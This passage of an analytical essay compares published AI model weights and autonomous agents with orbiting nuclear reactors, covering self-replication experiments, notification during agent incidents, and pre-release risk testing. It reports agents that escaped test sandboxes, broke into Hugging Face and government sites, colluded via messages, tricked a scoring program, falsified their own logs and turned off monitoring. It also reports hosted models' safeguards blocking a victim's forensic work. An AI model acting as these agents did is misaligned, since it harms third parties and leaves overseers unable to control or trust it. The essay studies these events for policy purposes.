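Such an agent would have to take its weights with it to be beyond recall, because one that relied on a hosted model would stop when the provider cut it off. Small open-weight models are therefore the most obvious candidates, since their weights are already public and they can run on modest hardware. Alternatively, a person or an agent could steal the weights of a hosted model.

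Black, Stickland and colleagues, in work that the UK's AI Security Institute published, built a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench and ran it on five of the leading models of the time. They found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many parts of the task and were improving rapidly. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a later test of the whole sequence, in which the success rate rose within twelve months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's most capable models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's.

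In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers reported on whether small open-weight models could copy themselves onto cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, it reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials.

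The researchers had removed some security steps from that test. They call its results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected more strongly in a post that Nolan's article quotes. He said that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the researchers had instructed the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. On this view, the experiment was set up to succeed and still did not show what the headline claimed.

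Kurtzer is right that the test did not show a model getting past working defences or deciding to spread without instructions. But someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent would instruct it to spread, and The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that internet-connected gadgets are typically poorly secured. The test is reasonable evidence of what larger open models can do on unprotected machines, but much weaker evidence of how far they would get on the real internet.

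Zhou and Freeman also forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying agents might be possible soon after. The forecast assumes that the past trend will continue and, less plausibly, that success in a simplified test will carry over to real devices.

Hardware is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The researchers ran a Google model with 26 billion weights on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a page of text would take about half an hour. Saxton tried a much smaller model, with one billion weights, on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home. It ran, but it reported switching on a garage light that was not on its list and does not exist. One evening's trial by an amateur proves little, but it illustrates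 how a model can run on a cheap device without working reliably.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two, unless vulnerable devices ran short first. That is slower than some computer worms and would give defenders time to notice. But defenders could not switch the agent off from a central point, and the researchers think that, unlike ordinary malicious software, it could work out how to use devices it had not encountered before. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to secure systems and also to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

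Nobody has publicly reported a lasting escape by an AI agent. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October, from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a confined environment. AI agents have done both of the latter, notably in the summer's attack on Hugging Face. Self-copying agents are therefore a possible third kind of unrecallable system, but published weights are the only kind already beyond recall.

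### How far the reactor comparison holds

Makers cannot recall an orbiting reactor or a published AI model, but the reactor is the easier problem in most other respects.

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 creates another copy with no further action by Moonshot, whereas the number of reactors in orbit grows only when somebody launches another. The closest parallel in space is the cloud of leaked coolant droplets, which nobody can collect either, though the droplets do not multiply indefinitely.

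A reactor left in a high orbit also becomes less dangerous over time, because its radioactivity decays. A file of weights does not deteriorate as long as people keep copying it to new disks, and a copy made in ten years will be identical to one made today. The model may even become more useful, because users can fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. A published model therefore has no equivalent of a sufficiently high orbit, where it could be left until it is safe.

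Radar can track a reactor in orbit, and its final fall can be forecast. The forecasts for Cosmos 954 were poor, but governments knew roughly when to expect it and which countries lay under its path, and afterwards the searchers had a strip of land to search. Published weights cannot be tracked this way, and Casper and colleagues report that researchers find it hard even to establish how far open-weight models have spread and what people use them for.

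A published model is safer than a reactor in low orbit in one respect. The reactor will come down whether or not anyone wants it to, but model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and most people who run them mean no harm. Counting copies therefore exaggerates the danger. But because the harm depends on what users do, a developer who wants to estimate it must predict the behaviour of strangers, which is harder than calculating drag. A self-copying agent would not be safer in this way, since it could keep running without anyone intending it to.

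#### What weakens the contrast

Nolan reports estimates that some of the strongest models have more than five trillion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, a model of that size would need 2.5 terabytes, the entire memory of more than 600 of the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment. Such models have to run in data centres, whose operators can see who their customers are and refuse them service. If a company published one, most people who could download it would be unable to use it.

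The Trump administration is reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. This would be a partial recall, making large models harder to use in the United States without deleting any copies. Hosts in other countries could continue to offer them, and compressed or smaller models would not be affected.

A published model can also lose some of its danger as newer models appear, even though the file stays the same. An attacker who uses last year's model to look for flaws in software may find that defenders with a better model have already repaired them. Nobody can calculate a half-life for this loss, and it varies by subject. Information that would help someone make a biological weapon remains about as dangerous after a better model appears.

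Defences can improve for other reasons too. Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding weaknesses at least as soon as attackers do and repairing them, and every device its maker secures is one fewer for a self-copying agent to use. But a published model is available to attackers at once, and a repair has to reach each device separately, whereas a safe orbit protected everyone beneath it without their having to do anything.

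### How far open models lag behind

Providers can withdraw a capability while it exists only in hosted models. The lag between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones is therefore roughly the time people have to discover a problem before there is a comparable model that cannot be recalled.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models lag the best closed models by six to twelve months. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came within one generation of the best American models, so open-weight developers were still close behind, though a generation is not a fixed length of time.

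The estimates concern models' overall ability, so a particular dangerous skill may reach open models sooner or later than they suggest. They also exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released. A government that counted on having at least six months could have less time than that.

Even so, the lag changes what a recall of a hosted model can achieve. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked because the problem was the behaviour of one version, which could be replaced. If the problem were an ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, the provider could withdraw its own model, but open-weight models would probably have the same skill some months later. The withdrawal would allow time to repair software or warn those at risk, but governments would have to use it quickly. COPUOS took almost fifteen years to agree on the 1992 Principles, roughly fifteen to thirty times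 the estimated lag.

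## What did the July 2026 agent incident show about notification?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where they were being tested and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For about a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not know its agents had been there. Both companies and a group of outside researchers have since published accounts, so we can trace who knew what and when.

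### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's summary of its investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that in late May, two months before the intrusion, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The managers who handled a security alert in early July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant.

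On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the alert to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the activity. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

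OpenAI sent one notice during this time. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes the software service, about a flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams customarily report such flaws to the maker, and OpenAI did so within about a day. It had no comparable custom for reporting what the agents had done. In a later statement quoted by TechRadar, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend.

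Principle 5 of the 1992 Principles requires notice as soon as the launching state knows of a malfunction. Under a similar rule for agents, OpenAI would have had to give notice in late May or, at the latest, on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would have had difficulty deciding whom to warn, because an agent on the internet, unlike a satellite, has no orbit that can be used to work out who is at risk. Its investigation later found that agents in an unrelated run had used leaked Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, so a closer look might have identified Hugging Face as a possible target. Even if nobody could name a likely victim, OpenAI could have notified a public authority.

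OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring did not cover these tests. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to spot this kind of behaviour with hindsight.

### From discovery to disclosure

The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and were active there until the 13th. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July.

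Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and said the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack but not which model powered them. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards, and did not mention that the attack might have come from a developer's own test.

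Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted models from leading companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so the properties that make such models impossible to recall helped the victim in this case.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert at OpenAI flagged agents breaking into the company's own research systems. Nobody yet connected the two events. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the name of one of OpenAI's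 servers in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they established the connection within a day of comparing it.

OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. It told the victim on the same day it learned that its agents were involved, and it told the public the next day. A notification rule could hardly require faster disclosure at that stage.

OpenAI's first statement, however, did not mention the signs from May and June. It said that the company's security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing for details while OpenAI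 gave no timetable for its report. The company described some of the earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August and published the full report on 26 August.

OpenAI labelled these findings preliminary and added to them later, much as a launching state should under Principle 5.

### OpenAI could stop the agents

The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. On 20 July the company blocked the test from running and cut off the agents' internet access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work on the family of internal models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. It had missed one saved version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

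The incident is therefore evidence about detection and notification, but offers little evidence about systems that nobody can recall. If the agents had copied their weights to other people's machines, as in the self-replication tests, or if the weights had already been public, OpenAI could have admitted responsibility just as quickly but would have had no way to end the attack. Clearing even its own computers took nine days.

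Shutting down the agents also did not undo everything they had done. They had copied some private data into public repositories, where others could have downloaded it before it was removed.

### The outside review

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

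The review corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the solutions within hours of making contact with one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

The reviewers also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The changes were small, but they matter for notification because a developer relies on its logs to tell a victim what happened, and the agents that caused the harm could alter some of them. Cosmos 954 could not change what American radar recorded, although the Soviet Union could withhold information about the satellite.

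OpenAI set the terms of the review, and they were narrow in several respects:

- The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two, and OpenAI invited them back twice.
- OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week of it. The activity in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
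- The researchers were not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and allowed the researchers to quote at most thirty extracts from the agents' raw reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They had to rely heavily on AI systems, which they call often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They acknowledge that their concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again influenced their judgements about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

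The review is good evidence of what the agents did that week. But its scope excluded the questions most relevant to notification: who inside OpenAI knew about the earlier signs, why nobody stopped the test, and whether the company should have warned anyone sooner. The public has mainly OpenAI's word on those points. The company admitted that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer a question about the omission.

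METR has since argued for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. It had reason to expect more of them, because an assessment it published in May, before the attack, documented 44 incidents in which agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### What came out in September

On 9 September, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least twelve more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Further disclosures later that month differ in how quickly OpenAI found the problem and told others about it.

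The quickest case was a new escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got online and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as described in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August OpenAI had told its responders to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as serious, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

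Earlier in September, OpenAI had told Democrats in the House of Representatives that it was building an automated shutdown (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Detection took minutes in the September case, down from about a week in July, but the company still could not count on a quick stop, even on its own computers. OpenAI published its account five days after the event and paused the training of its latest models.

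#### American government websites

On the same day, 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents collected public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had seen non-public SEC data. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents had posted some of the SEC's information elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to, and that OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

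Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time. Transluce found suspicious activity on other federal and state websites too, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. American trackers knew in 1978 whose satellite was falling, but an agent's traffic does not necessarily reveal its owner, so the victim may not know whom to ask.

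#### Australia

The slowest notification was about a breach in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said the agent had obtained public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the agents did not access anyone's medical records.

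The most detailed chronology is Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian* and OpenAI's own statement. It is a weak source on its own, but its main dates agree with the official ones. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older tests. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after finding it, the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia. Staff read the email the next day, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in the month and said that Altman did not mention the matter.

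The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on released emails and texts. But an email to a general inbox was a poor way to report that an AI agent had broken into a government system. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings earlier. Three days later, ABC News reported a breach at another Australian agency in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

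OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but took weeks to tell Australia. One plausible reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was asking. If so, victims who are unaware of an attack are likely to wait longest to be told, even though they most need to know.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The state says OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all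 the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the organisations it had notified. OpenAI has disclosed a lot about the Hugging Face case, but that does not answer the complaint that it chose which cases to disclose.

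The gap between 80 and 27 is hard to judge without knowing what the other incidents were. A loss of control might include both an agent briefly opening a blocked web page and one breaking into another company. OpenAI may have left out only trivial cases or some serious ones, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He is suing under a state law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, plus $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents once per defendant, the penalties would total about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and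 the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A company cannot report an incident its monitoring missed, so even 80 may be too low.

### Beside Cosmos 954

The Australian breach belongs in the comparison too, because it resembles the events of 1978 more closely than the attack on Hugging Face does.

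| | Cosmos 954, 1978 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Services Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected the event | The Soviet Union and the United States, before the crash | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, about two months later |
| Who knew the source | Both governments from the start | Nobody until 20 July | OpenAI, from mid-August |
| When the affected party was told | About six days before the crash by Washington, only afterwards by Moscow | Nine days after agents first ran commands on its servers | 84 days after the breach |
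| What the operator held back | The reactor at launch, then technical details for up to four months | The signs from May and June until August, and the agents' instructions | Its preliminary findings, for about four weeks |
| Who investigated | Canada, with American help | Hugging Face, OpenAI with outside security experts, and METR and Redwood on OpenAI's terms | OpenAI and the Australian government |

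The Soviet Union knew it had lost Cosmos 954 and kept quiet, so a duty to warn addressed the main failure. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing there. A duty that begins when the operator learns of the danger would have changed little that week unless it also covered the earlier warning signs or another rule had required OpenAI to monitor its tests.

The Soviet Union's silence also mattered less than it might have, because the United States could observe the satellite independently and told Canada. Australia had no ally that could do the same for it. Transluce has done some of this monitoring by searching the open web for traces of agents, but it found them months later and could not always tell whose they were.

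In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the incident but waited for a fuller account before telling Australia. Principle 5 is meant to prevent this kind of delay. The first notice need not be complete, and it goes to the UN Secretary-General as well as the states concerned, so it does not depend on a single official checking an inbox. If OpenAI had sent the basic facts to the Australian Signals Directorate in mid-August, the agency would have had them a month earlier.

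## Can an AI release be assessed in advance the way a launch is?

Earlier notice would have helped Australia, but notice cannot bring back model weights that are already public. Their developer has to judge the danger before publishing them, just as a launching state should before a launch under Principle 4. Space agencies have spent some sixty years working out a method for this, while AI developers and government testers are still developing theirs.

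### How a launch analysis works

NASA's Cassini probe left for Saturn on 15 October 1997 carrying about 33 kg of plutonium dioxide, more than any spacecraft before it. In August 1999 it flew past the Earth to gain speed, so a navigation error could in principle have sent it into the atmosphere at about 19 km a second, more than twice the speed of a satellite falling from low orbit. NASA published its estimates of the risk in an environmental impact statement in 1995 and a supplement in 1997.

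The analysts divided the flight into phases and listed what could go wrong in each, from an explosion on the pad to a loss of control on the way back to Earth. They estimated the probability of each accident from the flight record of the rocket and its components. Then they worked out what the generators would go through: blast, flying fragments, burning propellant, the heat of re-entry, or impact on water, soil or rock. Engineers had tested real capsules under such conditions, so the analysts could estimate how much plutonium would escape and how finely it would break up, which matters because only very small particles lodge deep in the lungs. They used weather data and population maps to estimate the radiation doses from the escaped material, then converted the doses into cancer deaths at a standard rate of about one for every 20 sieverts summed over everyone exposed.

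If accident i has probability p_i and would cause C_i deaths on average, the combined risk is the sum of the products, R = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … For Cassini, the 1997 supplement gave these main terms:

| Accident that releases plutonium | Probability | Average deaths if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the launch | 1 in 1,490 | 0.082 | 0.000055 |
| Later in the launch | 1 in 476 | 0.044 | 0.000092 |
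| Re-entry during the Earth flyby | 1 in 1.25 million | 120 | 0.000096 |

The total is about 0.00024 deaths, or roughly one death for every 4,000 such missions. A flyby accident accounts for about 40 per cent of that total, although its probability was below one in a million, so it was worth reducing the risk further. Navigators did this by keeping the probe on a course that would miss the Earth by thousands of kilometres until shortly before the flyby.

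The figures were less exact than they look. In 1995 NASA estimated that a flyby accident would cause 2,300 deaths, and two years later, after further analysis, it lowered the estimate to 120. Even the lower estimate assumes that very small doses of radiation cause cancer, which no study could test at this level. It implies a total dose of about 2,400 sieverts, which NASA expected some five billion people to share. That is around 0.0005 mSv each, or less than two hours of natural background radiation. Critics such as the physicist Michio Kaku thought NASA had badly underestimated how much plutonium would escape, and they could identify the step they disputed because NASA had published its calculation.

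### What testers measure in a model

For a model, the nearest equivalent to the plutonium on board is a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute measures this skill. Testers give each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience in security, and allow five attempts at each. They also have it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

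The result is a comparison with other models. In July 2026 the best open-weight model the institute had tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI thinks its figures slightly understate what open models can do, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of them. The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests, and when one model refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

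Testing a model only as released gives a lower bound on its danger, since users can retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks developers to attack their own models before publishing them, by fine-tuning them for harm, editing their weights and merging them with other models. These attacks are the closest thing in AI to firing fragments at a plutonium capsule to test it. The framework is the joint work of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

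### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI uses the "High" label for a model that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

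Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and gave the model a web browser while training it on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

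Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below High in both areas. OpenAI's internal safety group accepted that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High either. On the second question, OpenAI found that some other open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

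The margins were narrower than that summary suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A test on which the best models nearly match experts has little room to show that a new model is more dangerous. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was safe enough.

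The experiment's design is better than its use as a standard for release. OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match, so the test probably went further than most misuse would have gone in 2025. But it covered only the training methods and tools available that summer, and OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, also set the threshold and judged the result.

Comparing a release with existing open models can also miss gradual change. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little to the previous one, but many small additions can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. Launch licensing avoids this problem because one mission's plutonium does not make the next mission's plutonium acceptable.

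### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can also try to reduce the hazard itself by filtering the training data. The best published result is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, who removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

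Filtering a model's training data did not prevent the model from using dangerous information that someone gave it. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore have no training on a pathogen and still be able to explain a paper it finds on that pathogen. This matters more now that people commonly run models as agents with web access.

OpenAI itself made the failed attempt on gpt-oss, in the study by Wallace and colleagues. Outsiders cannot say what went wrong, because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. In the wider results, Casper and colleagues see filtering work fairly well when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a narrow topic or is meant to change a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking at all, because attacking a system and defending it require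 largely the same knowledge.

Safeguards that developers add after training have a worse record. Tse and colleagues cite work in which leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In those cases the model had kept the knowledge but stopped showing it, so an assessor who tested it only before the fine-tuning would have counted it as safe.

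### Releasing in stages

A launch is a single event, whereas a developer can release a model in stages and stop between them. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security companies first tried the model in controlled settings, then a wider group used it on Z.ai's own computers. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the hosted stages, it could still have withdrawn the model, and it could learn from real use, which no laboratory test reproduces.

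Under the framework's release criteria, a developer may release a green-zone model in full if the risk is acceptable for both the original and versions deliberately made harmful. The developer should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Because nobody can recall released weights, the framework applies a lower danger threshold to open models than to hosted models with the same abilities.

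The framework does not specify how much lower. It calls for a "holistic judgment" of who might use the model, what they could make it do, where it would run and how well society could cope. Two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, much as two states could disagree about whether a disposal system is "highly reliable". The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. That is hard to reconcile with the self-replication experiments on open models, in which Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 went furthest.

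### Kimi K3: other governments test a model

Under the 1992 Principles, other states see only what the launching state chooses to publish, but two foreign governments tested Kimi K3 itself. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which combines two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The second is the 32-step company network.

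| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Attacks that gained full control, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 tries | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The average of 76 per cent comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

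The evaluation showed that Kimi K3 was the most capable open model at hacking that the institutes had tested, but was well behind the best hosted models. The single complete attack showed that it could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

Much remained uncertain. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests, so they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. One success in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 40 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and its builders had deliberately put a route in it. Its steps also differ in difficulty, as TechInformed points out, so reaching step 17 does not mean a model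 is half as capable as one that finishes.

The institutes reported no test of a fine-tuned version, and the weights needed for a thorough test had not yet been released. They also did not examine biology, or how the model behaves when it has not been told to attack anything. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the model escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

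The American evaluators' government had an interest in the result. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials were accusing Moonshot that week of copying Anthropic's Fable model by training on its answers. British participation and the use of a public benchmark, which anyone can rerun, reduce this concern. A more serious limit is that neither institute could have delayed the release. They assessed the model in time for defenders to prepare, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

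#### The next model

The result was soon out of date. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material included and 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3.

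Comparing a model with and without a safeguard is good practice, and few developers publish such figures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account unusually frank for a product launch. But the cuts to training had little effect. The full training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10. The new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training, so Moonshot could withhold some practice at hacking but not general programming skill. Moonshot also noted that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, which is the argument from existing models again.

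In December Britain's AISI tested the published weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model from June, and refused none of the tasks. In July the two governments could reassure the public that the best open model was far behind. Less than five months later, an open model from the same company had reached the level the leaders were at in June.

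### Where the method breaks down

The Cassini analysts could multiply the probability of an accident by the deaths it would cause because the quantities involved were fixed. The probe carried 33 kg of plutonium dioxide, and physicists know how that material decays, burns and breaks. But an AI model's abilities can grow after testers measure them on release day, as users connect it to new tools or train it further.

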